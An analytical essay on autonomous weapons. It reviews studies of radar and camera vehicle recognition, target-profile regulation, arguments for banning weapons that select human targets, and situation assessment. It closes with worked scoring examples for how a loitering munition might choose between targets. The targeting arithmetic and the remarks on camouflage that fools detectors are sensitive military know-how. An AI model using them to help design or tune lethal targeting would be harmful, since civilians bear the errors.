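The clearest evidence comes from a radar study, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air in five kinds of scene and tested ten classification methods on the images. When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best method classified 96.4 percent correctly. When the methods were trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes, the best result was 33.6 percent. It was 43.1 percent when the radar looked down at a steeper angle than in training. Changing the radar's frequency band or the polarization of its waves reduced accuracy much less, with best results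 of 89.2 and 84.6 percent respectively.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows why new terrain is so damaging to recognition. The first test used MSTAR, a set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark ever since. A modern network scored 99.1 percent on it. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained the network again. It still scored 73.3 percent, when guessing would give 10. The ground differed so much between classes that the network could usually identify the vehicle from the ground alone. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had the same fault, and an ordinary accuracy figure doesn't reveal it.

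The newer ATRNet-STAR images have the same problem. With the vehicle removed from the images, the network still scored 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. In new scenes it scored 22.8 percent on whole images and 30.8 percent when Shaya showed it only the vehicle, so the background now lowered its accuracy. A larger model that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, and scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for these two networks, so the ranking is unreliable, but both perform poorly in new scenes.

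Another of Shaya's experiments tested the effect of gaps in the reference library. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and 10 other types at only one of them, then tested it on those 10 at the other angle. With the angles 45 degrees apart, it got 9 percent right, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. It assigned 89.5 percent of the images to one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. The gap in the library therefore usually led to a wrong identification, when "unknown" would have been the useful answer. The network scored 68.6 percent on the 30 types, so anyone who tested only those would have thought it fairly competent.

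As a simple remedy, Shaya suggests that software compare the aircraft's known viewing angle with that of the nearest reference image of each candidate type, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This would help a reconnaissance aircraft more than a munition that has lost its communication link.

Camera tests usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises how well a detector finds objects and avoids false alarms across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough. The score is not the percentage of vehicles found, and it can't be compared with the radar accuracies.

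Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector to find vehicles, without distinguishing between types, in infrared images from three sets of drone footage. It scored 63.3 on images held back from those sets, 50.8 on a similar set it had never seen, and 25.6 on footage from much lower flights, where vehicles look larger and the view is different. Adding real infrared images from the new settings to the training data raised the last two scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Adding artificial infrared images, generated from ordinary photographs of the same settings and combined with greyscale copies, raised them to 62.4 and 41.6 at best. Much of the loss therefore comes from missing data, and an army that can photograph an area beforehand can recover some of it.

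The effect of weather is harder to assess. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, some rain, and objects partly hidden by trees. The detectors had to find people and vehicles, but not tell a tank from a van. The best scored 29.3 under a lenient rule for how far the detector's box must overlap the correct one. Under a stricter rule, no detector reached 10 on small objects seen from the air. Some of the low scores are unfair, because the detector's box left out a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effect of snow can't be separated from the effect of viewpoint. The test does establish that detectors trained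 on civilian pictures are not good enough for this work, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

Camouflage also makes recognition harder, even at close range. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles were still plain to see, so the difficulty lay mainly in telling one type from another. Using image-editing software to add artificial foliage and netting to some of the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from practice with half-hidden vehicles. The method that worked best for foliage and netting did not help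 with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. The score there was 75.4 without the artificial pictures and 70.9 with them, though the test used only 69 images.

An enemy can also try to be misidentified. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes the long history of dummy tanks and mock airbases. Few published tests have tried physical decoys against learned classifiers, but a good decoy is designed to resemble the class of target the weapon is seeking, so better recognition of that class may not help. Researchers have also designed vehicle surfaces to mislead detectors. The designs in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) keep the vehicle's shape and blend in with its surroundings.

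### What can tests before deployment establish?

A test can measure error rates in the conditions it samples. It can also expose shortcuts if testers check, as Shaya did, how the software performs with the vehicle removed. He needed only two extra training runs for each setting, so expense is a poor reason to skip this check.

It is much harder to show that a serious error is rare. If a detector raises no false alarm on n harmless vehicles, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To support the 0.1 percent in the table, they would need to test about 3,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. Each would have to be a separate case, and successive frames of a video are too similar to count separately. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from 80 videos. Even with enough separate cases, the figure would hold only for places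 that resemble the test site.

A good result at one site doesn't show which detector to buy. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines on the surface from drones and ground vehicles, found that the ranking of detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar sites, and that larger models were not consistently more robust to the change of site. Testing at more sites would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the enemy chooses some of the conditions and may do so after seeing how the weapon behaves.

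A test also can't determine how well a model must perform to be good enough. Liezenga and colleagues call this an open question whose answer depends heavily on context. These are all research models. Armed forces may have better ones, trained on more relevant images, but Boulanin and Verbruggen note that such datasets are often classified, so outsiders can't check.

### Target profiles

In *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes proposes regulating recognition directly. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. For a simple anti-personnel mine, this may be a weight of more than 10 kg, and for an anti-vehicle mine, more than 150 kg. For a munition that uses an image classifier to find armoured vehicles, it is any pattern of pixels that raises the "armoured vehicle" score above the threshold.

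Moyes contrasts such weapons with a gun or an ordinary bomb, where a person decides where and when to apply force. A weapon with a target profile applies force to anything that fits the profile, and the commander doesn't know exactly where or when that will happen. The profile never exactly matches what its designers intended to target. If it covers anything heavier than 10 kg, for example, it can include a child or a cow. A narrow profile will miss some real targets, while a crude one will include other things and so needs tighter limits on where people may use it.

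A commander therefore has to know about the unintended matches as well as the intended ones. Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets armoured vehicles, they leave out that it also responds to civilian vehicles, which is the most important fact in a town. He adds that the things that trigger a learned classifier by mistake may look nothing like the target to a person.

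Shaya's experiments support this last point. The profile his network had learned included the ground near the vehicle, although an engineer would describe it as "the shape of this vehicle on radar". A commander who relied on that description would have been wrong about what the weapon responds to, and the engineer might have been wrong too.

Moyes suggests several rules, including these:

- Nobody may use profiles that change, or that the weapon develops for itself, during use.
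- Where a profile fits both civilian and military objects, nobody may use the weapon where the two are mixed together, or else the user must keep civilians out.
- Users must understand their weapon's profiles, including which things other than military objectives might fit.
- Users may not assume, when they judge whether an attack is lawful, that the weapon will recognise and spare civilians.

The last rule concerns a common proposal to give weapons a second profile of things they must not attack, such as ambulances. Moyes objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, whereas a list of protected shapes leaves civilians to prove their status to a sensor. Commanders might also attack more often, or in places they know less about, because they trust the filter. This seems to be a good argument against relying on such a filter but a weaker one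 against fitting it, because once a crew has launched the munition, software that can only hold back a strike will not add a victim. The danger is that the crew will launch when it otherwise would not have, and Moyes's rule deals with that if commanders obey it.

The demand that users understand their profiles is the hardest to apply to learned classifiers. If it means knowing which features the network uses, few existing systems would meet it. It could instead mean knowing from thorough tests what the weapon does and doesn't attack in a particular kind of place. This second standard is achievable and closer to what Moyes asks for, since he does not expect commanders to know the sensor values. But it would rule out using the weapon in places unlike those in the tests.

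### Should a profile represent people?

Moyes also proposes to ban profiles of people altogether. Maya Brehm argues for this more fully in *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, partly because of the risk of mistakes. The law allows attacks on members of the armed forces, on members of organised armed groups with a continuous combat function, and on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. It protects anyone who is surrendering, or who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. These categories depend on context and on what people are doing and why. A camera can detect a rifle, but a shepherd may carry one, and a soldier left defenceless by a wound may still be holding one.

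Target recognition in sentry weapons was crude in 2017. Those surveyed by Boulanin and Verbruggen could recognise a human being but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. One South Korean model, since retired, could recognise raised arms as surrender, but this would not protect an unconscious person, who cannot raise their arms.

In most towns fighters are a small minority, so even a good detector of fighters would raise mostly false alarms. Brehm adds that the errors would affect some groups more than others. In American "signature strikes", drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because the men's behaviour or appearance seemed to fit that of militants. Critics argue that such criteria weaken the protection of civilian men of military age in particular. Software that learned from similar judgements could have the same effect.

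One reply is that armed forces can keep civilians out of the area, as they must with some minefields, so that the software needs only to recognise a human being. Brehm objects that this shifts the burden of proof, since anyone inside would have to show that they are not a target. The zone also doesn't protect soldiers inside it who are wounded or want to surrender. This seems to me the more decisive problem, because it remains even if no civilians enter.

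Others reply that better software will solve the problem. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that breaks encoded legal and ethical rules. Brehm regards this as an imaginary fix because applying the law takes judgement about particular circumstances, not calculation. She may be right about the hardest categories. But the case for a ban gets weaker as software improves if it rests on what software fails to recognise, and computer vision has improved a great deal since she wrote.

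Her other argument is that people should die in war only because another person had a reason to kill them and could have chosen not to. A human attacker can spare a lawful target, but a weapon that fires whenever a profile matches makes no such choice, and it reduces the person to a set of measurements. This argument applies to soldiers as much as to civilians, and it does not depend on how accurate the weapon is.

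This argument seems to apply to the armoured vehicle too. The munition kills the crew without anyone considering them, and they might have been about to surrender. Moyes distinguishes between using a profile to identify people as targets and harming people by attacking an object, but this distinction does little to change the harm to the crew. Brehm accepts that many of her objections extend to weapons used against objects, which she says may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined.

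The case for treating people differently from objects is therefore strongest when it combines both arguments. An armoured vehicle is a fairly good sign that its occupants are combatants and does not change from hour to hour, whereas a human outline indicates almost nothing about a person's status, which can change in a second. States have drawn a similar line before by banning anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers while allowing some comparable weapons against objects.

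### Who controls recognition?

Somebody has to choose the threshold before the munition flies, as well as the training images and the class of target. That person may be a programmer who thinks of the threshold as a technical detail. In the worked example, the stricter threshold avoids about 19 false alarms but results in two or three more missed targets. Whether that is better depends on how much the targets matter and what the other vehicles are, which a commander is supposed to judge and a programmer cannot know. The commander should therefore at least know the threshold and what it implies for the area in question.

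The crew's choice of area matters as much, because it determines how many other things could match. Sending the munition to a road where scouts have just seen an armoured column raises its accuracy more than most software improvements do. But none of these choices selects a particular vehicle. Unless someone is watching, the software alone determines whether the vehicle in front of it belongs to the class.

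## Can a machine assess a situation?

Suppose that the munition's software has labelled a vehicle correctly, and it is an armoured vehicle of the class the crew wants. It may still be a wreck that its own crew left two days ago. The crew may be climbing out with their hands up, or the vehicle may be standing next to a house where doctors have set up a clinic. Recognition gives the same label each time. Situation assessment has to supply the circumstances, and software can measure some signs of them:

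| Circumstance | What software could measure | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | A cold engine, open hatches, no movement for a day | A crew asleep nearby |
| Surrendering | People outside the vehicle, raised arms, a turret turned away | A crew that has offered to surrender by radio and stayed inside |
| Beside a clinic | The distance to a building on a list of protected sites | A clinic that opened last week in an ordinary house |

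A better camera would help with the first two rows, but hardly at all with the new clinic, which may look like every other house in the street. People nearby know some of the most important facts, which a camera can't see from the air.

### Levels of assessment

Engineers who combine data from several sensors often use the JDL model, which the Joint Directors of Laboratories, an American military research body, drew up in the 1980s. It divides the work into levels. Steinberg and Bowman, in *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model*, give the levels these names, and the munition illustrates them:

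- **Level 0, signal or feature assessment:** the software finds edges and hot spots in the image.
- **Level 1, entity assessment:** it classifies, locates and tracks one vehicle.
- **Level 2, situation assessment:** it works out how things relate, for example that the vehicle belongs to a column or that people are standing beside it.
- **Level 3, impact assessment:** it predicts consequences, such as when the column will reach a village.
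- **Level 4, process assessment:** it adjusts its own sensing, perhaps by circling for a better view.

Steinberg and Bowman also discuss an extension, level 5 or "user refinement", for the part that people play.

Recognition covers levels 0 and 1, and situation assessment, as defined at the start, covers levels 2 and 3. In *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg includes scene understanding and the analysis of how a force is organised in level 2, and says that level 3 was originally called threat assessment. Information from the higher levels can also help with recognition. For example, a blurred shape in a column of tanks is more likely to be a tank than the same shape in a farmyard.

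The level numbers used to describe fusion have no single meaning. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming conventions still in use, and "Level 2" can mean situation assessment in one and the merging of image features in another. If a manufacturer advertises "Level 2 fusion", a buyer therefore still doesn't know whether the weapon can distinguish a parked military column from a queue of refugees' cars.

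Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with complex systems, defined situation awareness in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status. For example, an observer might perceive three people next to a vehicle, comprehend that they are surrendering, and project that they will still be there when a munition arrives. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on human operators. Software can follow hundreds of objects without tiring, so its main difficulty is more likely to be comprehension.

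Soldiers sometimes use the term "situational awareness" much more broadly. One US Army publication defines it as an understanding of the operational environment that includes political, cultural, economic and demographic factors. A machine might have fairly good awareness of a column's movements but none of why the local militia changed sides last month. People who disagree about whether machines can have situational awareness may be using different definitions.

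### What does threat-evaluation software compute?

Air defence provides the simplest example of automated assessment. Threat-evaluation software ranks approaching objects by the danger they pose, and much of its input is geometry. If **r** is an object's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship, then:

closing speed = −(**r** · **v**) / |**r**|

time to closest approach, t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

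miss distance = |**r** + t**v**|

Closing speed is the rate at which the distance between the ship and the object shrinks. Miss distance is how far from the ship the object will pass if it holds its course and speed.

Suppose two aircraft are each 20 km away and flying at 250 metres per second. Leaving height aside, they might look like this:

| Course | Closing speed | Time to closest approach | Miss distance |
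|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the ship | 250 m/s | 80 seconds | 0 km |
| 30 degrees off that line | 217 m/s | 69 seconds | 10 km |

Closing speed barely separates the two aircraft, and ranking them by time to closest approach puts the less threatening one first. Designers therefore combine several measures. They can add height, radar emissions, and whether the aircraft answers an electronic request to identify itself. Somebody has to decide how much weight each measure gets.

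None of these measures is intent. An airliner whose route happens to cross the ship can produce the first row of the table, and so can an attacker. To get from movement to intent, software needs assumptions about how attackers and other aircraft behave. Bayes' rule gives one way of combining them:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (how often attackers show this evidence ÷ how often others do)

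If 90 percent of attackers fly straight at the ship and ignore its radio calls, and 3 percent of other aircraft do the same, this behaviour multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. If one approaching aircraft in 200 is an attacker, the probability of an attack rises to about 13 percent. If intelligence officers expect a raid and put the starting figure at one in five, it rises to about 88 percent. The radar track is identical in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from a judgement that people made before the aircraft appeared.

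Intent hardly matters when the target is a missile, because nothing harmless flies at a warship at twice the speed of sound a few metres above the waves. Its speed and path are nearly enough to identify it as a threat. The same method works poorly for the munition, which searches for vehicles that may pose no immediate danger to anyone. A parked armoured vehicle may be a lawful target even though its closing speed is zero, and an ambulance driving fast towards friendly troops would be scored as a threat.

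### Suchman's argument

Some critics think no amount of such computation will be enough when the target is a person. Lucy Suchman (2016) made this case to the diplomats in Geneva in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. She is an anthropologist who spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, and she belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

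Suchman argues that no order or law can list every circumstance in which it applies. Soldiers have to work out whether a rule covers the case in front of them, which takes abilities that the rule doesn't describe. She sees this vagueness as a strength because it lets a rule guide people in situations that its writers never imagined. A machine, on her account, can direct itself only if its designers have unambiguously specified the conditions under which it should act.

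The law of distinction gives designers no such specification. Suchman says that the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense and that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A programmer cannot turn either into a recognition algorithm. Like Brehm, she says that detecting a human being is not enough to identify an enemy fighter, especially in wars where most fighters wear no uniform. She concludes that weapons which select human targets by themselves violate the law and that states should prohibit them. Her "human targets" include vehicles and buildings with people inside, so the conclusion applies to the munition.

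Suchman also argues that testing cannot show that a machine will assess situations reliably. She draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between a program that meets its specification and a system that can judge whether the specification fits the conditions it encounters. Simulations can check the program against its specification, but reliability in the field requires repeated trials under close to real conditions, or experience of the system in use. Suchman thinks neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences.

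Suchman says her argument rests on empirical evidence and not on principle, yet she also holds that the problem is unsolvable. A lack of progress up to 2016 could show at most that nobody had solved it by then.

### Does the argument survive the replies?

One reply is that some settings need very little interpretation. Suchman accepts this and excludes from her argument defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an incoming uncrewed device. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, is an obvious example. But its setting is simple partly because a captain decides when to switch the gun on, and is unlikely to leave it on while friendly helicopters are landing.

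Even air defence systems can misjudge a situation when the setting is less orderly. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile because it was flying like one, and had no information that friendly aircraft were flying back along that route.

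The reply about narrow settings limits Suchman's conclusion. A commander might send the munition over a stretch of desert where scouts have seen only enemy armour for days. Very little would then depend on the software's interpretation, so her reasoning doesn't support a ban on every such use. The interpretation would still matter if soldiers there tried to surrender.

People also misjudge situations. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. Suchman acknowledges that people find such judgements difficult, and thinks they are getting harder because battle zones and combatants are less clearly marked, military networks carry more noise, and automation leaves less time.

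It is therefore fairer and more useful to compare software with the people who would otherwise do the job, in the same conditions and with the same information, than with a perfect observer. If the software makes fewer fatal mistakes, that counts heavily in its favour. But a tired officer's mistake affects one ship, while a fault in the software may affect every munition that carries it, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it repeatedly.

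There may also be no agreed answer to compare a machine's assessment with. The Defense Ethics Committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, and notes that soldiers do not currently always resolve such situations the same way. If experienced soldiers disagree about what to do, an "accuracy" score partly measures agreement with whichever soldiers labelled the data.

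The strongest reply to Suchman is that the technology has changed. Vision-language models, trained on pictures and text together, can describe a scene and answer questions about it, such as whether the people next to a vehicle have raised their arms. They can do this without a programmer having written a rule for raised arms, which undermines the premise that designers must give a machine an unambiguous rule for each condition. Her statement that nobody had made progress is also out of date.

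Suchman says in a footnote that machine learning does not solve the problem, because learning algorithms still need data in specified formats and cannot take in an open-ended range of inputs. That point was stronger in 2016 than it is now, since a model that accepts images, speech and text is much less restricted. But a munition can still use only what its sensors and data link provide. Like a human pilot, it would not learn of the offer to surrender over the radio unless someone passed it on.

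Her point about testing has held up better. The recognition tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier measured whether software could find or name a vehicle. Testing assessment would require footage with reliable labels for whether a crew was surrendering or why a group of men had gathered. A camera can show raised arms but can't confirm an intention, so the labels would have to come from later investigation or somebody's opinion.

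Rare cases are harder to test. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, testers would need footage of about 300 separate surrenders, from the right height and in the right kind of place, to show that a model misses fewer than one in 100, and the model could not miss any of them. Actors could stage the surrenders, but the model might then do well on those and badly on frightened people who behave differently, such as by running away from the vehicle or lying flat beside it.

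The claim that machines cannot in principle interpret a situation looks much weaker than it did, but Suchman also places the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons, and that still seems right. A model's ability to describe a photograph well is poor evidence that it will notice the one surrender in a thousand attacks. A manufacturer could provide the proof for a narrow use long before it could do so for use in a town.

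### Two French senses of "situation assessment"

France's position depends on humans doing part of the situation assessment. Yet the English text from the Defense Ethics Committee lists situation assessment both as one of the machine's computations and as a duty that commanders may not give up. The text therefore seems to both allow and forbid commanders to delegate it to a machine.

Translation explains part of the problem. In the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the machine performs an "évaluation de l'environnement", an evaluation of its surroundings, while command performs an "appréciation de situation". The English version translates both as "situation assessment". It also translates "prérogatives" as "duties", which shifts the emphasis from a power that belongs to the commander to something the commander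 owes to others. The text supports both readings, because the Committee wants safeguards against commanders giving the prerogative up.

In a footnote, the committee defines the commander's assessment as logical reasoning in which the commander considers all the factors that influence the military situation and decides what to do to accomplish the mission. This goes well beyond levels 2 and 3 of the JDL model, which produce a description rather than a choice of action. The munition might compute that six people are standing within 30 metres of a vehicle and will probably stay there. The commander has to decide whether destroying the vehicle is worth the risk to those six people, given what the vehicle is guarding and what else could stop it.

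The machine and the commander are therefore doing different things, but the commander's judgement can depend heavily on the machine's output. A commander who has never seen the square may get most of the relevant factors from software. If the software misses the six people, the commander can reason faultlessly from what is on the screen and still order a strike that kills them. Leaving the final judgement to a human does little to prevent this unless the commander has another source of information.

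In January 2025 the French Defence Ethics Committee returned to the subject in its broader *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which covers software that supports decisions as well as software in weapons. The opinion's eighth principle is that human decisions about using such systems must remain subordinate to the assessment of the situation, for which command is responsible at the strategic, operational or tactical level. Evaluating a risk and deciding whether to accept it must also remain human prerogatives.

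The French text of that opinion, the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, mostly distinguishes the two senses, using "évaluation de situation" for what AI might contribute in combat and "appréciation de situation" for what command does. But the committee also says that AI can provide a better "appréciation" of the operational environment.

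Under combat decisions, the committee lists situational assessment as a possible use of AI and describes DeMAIA, a system for crews of the Griffon armoured vehicle. DeMAIA detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them, which is recognition by the definitions used here. The committee also describes software that searches data collected over long periods for suspicious activity or the presence of civilians. This is closer to assessment, but the committee names no system that does it.

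The 2025 opinion is strongest on disagreement between commander and machine. The committee says commanders must be able to use their own assessment, experience and intuition, or talk to their staff, and may decide differently from what the system proposes. It considers doubt about the machine's results legitimate and says this doubt should lead commanders to make checks whenever possible. All this assumes that commanders have made their own assessment to compare with the machine's.

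The committee also wants software to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a decision-maker is overloaded and must act fast. An overloaded commander cannot make a separate assessment. A commander who accepts the proposed solution is therefore relying on the machine's account of the situation, and perhaps on its choice of action too, so in practice the two activities have become one.

The committee could answer that a human assessed the situation earlier. It recommends that command be able to adjust the level of automation to the circumstances, so a commander might decide in advance that the software should handle a mass drone attack. This answer is reasonable for a ship expecting such an attack, but for any weapon it works only if the earlier assessment still fits the facts when the weapon acts.

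### How long does an assessment made before launch stay valid?

The 2021 opinion leaves commanders to set the time limit for each mission. The French Defence Ethics Committee was stricter about military operations in space. *Avis sur l'éthique de la défense spatiale* (2022) requires command to ensure the "permanence", or continuity, of situation assessment, along with the decisions on classification, targeting and neutralisation that follow from it. A crew that launched a munition and then stopped watching the square could not meet that standard. Demanding more continuity in orbit than over a village is odd, because most objects in orbit follow predictable paths.

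A simple model shows what a fixed time limit can and cannot do. Suppose that changes which would alter the commander's decision happen at random, at an average rate of c per square kilometre per hour. The chance that none has happened after t hours in an area of A square kilometres is:

chance that the assessment still holds = e^(−cAt)

With invented rates for the munition's 100 square kilometres, this gives:

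| Average time between important changes in the square | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (empty desert) | 88% | 61% | 22% |
| 20 minutes (edge of a town) | 22% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Area and time have the same effect in this formula. Cutting the desert square to a quarter of its size raises the six-hour figure from 22 to 69 percent, as would cutting the time to an hour and a half. This supports Article 36's view that a larger area and a longer flight both reduce control. It also shows why the same two-hour limit could be defensible in one place and reckless in another. Real changes are less regular than the formula assumes, because people leave for work at the same hour and a rumour of a ceasefire can fill a road in minutes.

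The commander's assessment would lapse for several kinds of reason:

- The people or objects in the square have changed, because civilians have arrived, friendly troops have moved in or the vehicle's crew has surrendered.
- The reason for the attack has gone, perhaps because of a ceasefire or because the bridge that the vehicles threatened has already fallen.
- Somebody discovers that the assessment was wrong from the start, as when a "warehouse" turns out to be the new clinic.
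- The weapon is no longer in the state that the commander counted on, for instance because fog has blinded its camera.

The munition might detect some changes in its surroundings and most faults in its own sensors. It cannot detect a ceasefire, and can be informed of one only if somebody can contact it. The 2021 opinion partly addresses this problem. Its questions for legal reviewers include whether the machine must report unexpected events and uncertainty to soldiers. It also requires the chain of command to explicitly validate any new employment framework, even in an emergency.

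Before launch, a commander could list the facts on which the attack depends, such as "no people outside the vehicles" and "no civilian traffic on the north road". The weapon would break off the attack if it detected that one of these was false or could no longer check them. This is a sensible use of automated assessment because, like a filter that spares ambulances, it could only prevent a strike.

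The time limit would then have to account for the changes that the weapon cannot detect. The commander would need to estimate how often those happen in that place, and should set the limit well below the average interval between them. At the edge of the town in the table, if the weapon could detect none of the changes, even a five-minute limit would leave about a one in five chance that the commander's assessment was out of date.

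## How does a machine decide whether to attack?

Suppose the munition has found two armoured vehicles and the commander's assessment of the square still holds. The software now has several actions to choose from. It can attack one vehicle or the other, circle for another look, keep searching, or break off. Engineers usually treat this as a search for the best permitted action:

chosen action = the action with the highest score among those that break no constraint

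The score estimates how well an action serves the objective, such as destroying vehicles that matter to the enemy. A large enough gain can outweigh anything that only lowers the score, but a constraint, such as the edge of the square, rules an action out whatever its score.

### Two vehicles and one munition

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is a vehicle of the sought class | 0.92 | 0.85 |
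| Value if destroyed | 10 | 6 |
| Civilians nearby | 3 | 0 |

Somebody assigned the values before launch, perhaps because vehicles near a certain bridge matter more to the operation. The simplest score multiplies probability by value, which gives 9.2 for A and 5.1 for B. Holding fire scores 0. Designers can then subtract a penalty for each civilian, add constraints, or do both:

| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
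|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.2 | 5.1 | Attack A |
| Penalty of 1 per civilian | 6.2 | 5.1 | Attack A |
| Penalty of 2 per civilian | 3.2 | 5.1 | Attack B |
| Penalty of 2, and probability of at least 0.9 | 3.2 | Ruled out | Attack A |
| No attacks near civilians | Ruled out | 5.1 | Attack B |
| No attacks near civilians, and probability of at least 0.9 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Hold fire |

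The choice switches from A to B when the penalty per civilian passes about 1.37, the gap of 4.1 between the two scores divided by three civilians. Whoever sets the penalty at 1 rather than 2 therefore chooses A over B without seeing either vehicle. That person may be an engineer who finished the work years earlier, and the commander may never learn what the penalty is.

The fourth row shows the most worrying result. A programmer might add the 0.9 requirement to protect tractors, but it removes B from the list, so the munition attacks A, the vehicle with three civilians beside it. Holding fire would score better than attacking A only if the penalty exceeded about 3.07. Two sensible safeguards can therefore produce a worse result together than one of them alone, and nobody would notice this by reading each rule separately.

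### An uncertain picture and an irreversible act

Candidate A has a probability of 0.92, but the munition can only attack or not attack, and if it attacks, the explosion is the same as it would be at a probability of 1.

The scores above also treat hitting the wrong object as no worse than holding fire, since both add nothing. This is clearly wrong if the object is a tractor with a driver. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, V the value of destroying a real target, and L the harm of hitting the wrong thing, measured on the same scale. Attacking then beats holding fire only if:

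p × V > (1 − p) × L

At a threshold of 0.9, the expected harm and benefit of attacking are equal when L is nine times V. A programmer who sets that threshold has in effect judged that a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a right hit is good.

Planning under uncertainty keeps the probability in the calculation, so the software can also work out whether more information is worth gathering. If L is 20, attacking B at once scores 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 20, or 2.1. Suppose that circling first would establish what the object is, but would subtract 1 from the score for fuel and time. The munition would then attack only if B was real, so circling first scores 0.85 × 6 − 1, or 4.1, and is the better choice.

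If the recognition software passes on only the label "armoured vehicle", the planner treats the label as certain. Attacking then scores 6 and circling scores 5, so the munition attacks immediately. The planner has made no error, but the software removed the only reason to circle and look again when it replaced a probability with a label.

*Intelligent Autonomy in Robotic Systems* (Campbell, 2011) describes a common mismatch in robotics between perception, which deals in probabilities, and planning, which has to commit to an action. Cornell University's driverless car completed a 2007 competition but slammed on its brakes 53 times during the six-hour course. Eighteen of those stops were near a single concrete barrier that jutted out from the others, which the perception software mistook for another car.

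Needless braking does fairly little harm. The equivalent for a weapon is holding fire, and designers can make that the default for a munition searching for vehicles. This is harder for a ship's gun facing a missile, because the crew may die if the gun holds fire.

### Rules, planners, learned policies and language models

The oldest method is to use fixed rules. An air defence gun might fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed and height while the crew has automatic mode switched on. Such rules make the gun predictable, but they handle trade-offs badly. For A and B, there would need to be a separate rule for every combination of probability, value and civilians that the people writing the rules could think of.

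A planner uses a formula to handle the trade-offs. People can inspect the formula's weights, but the planner's choices may still surprise them, as in the fourth row of the table. Planning several steps ahead under uncertainty takes a lot of computing, because the software has to account for what it might detect after each action and what it would do then.

A learned policy is a neural network that turns a description of the situation directly into an action. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the network acts repeatedly in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the network to increase its score. Engineers could put the same numbers into the reward function: 10 for destroying a vehicle like A, minus 2 for each civilian harmed. After training, though, nobody can find the 2 by inspecting the network. And because a large enough expected reward can outweigh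 the penalty, a policy trained this way may carry out an attack that will kill civilians, unless separate software forbids it.

In published research on air combat, the learned part of the system often doesn't choose the target. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for fights beyond visual range, the learned policy picks changes in heading, height and speed, and decides whether to fire. Ordinary code then selects the target and the missile. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a high-level policy switches each aircraft between three trained behaviours: gaining a position behind an enemy, attacking, and evading. These behaviours receive information only about the nearest enemy aircraft, so the designer's decision to use "nearest" largely determines which aircraft is attacked. Saying that "the AI decides to fire" may therefore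 be true of either system but misleading about who or what chose the target.

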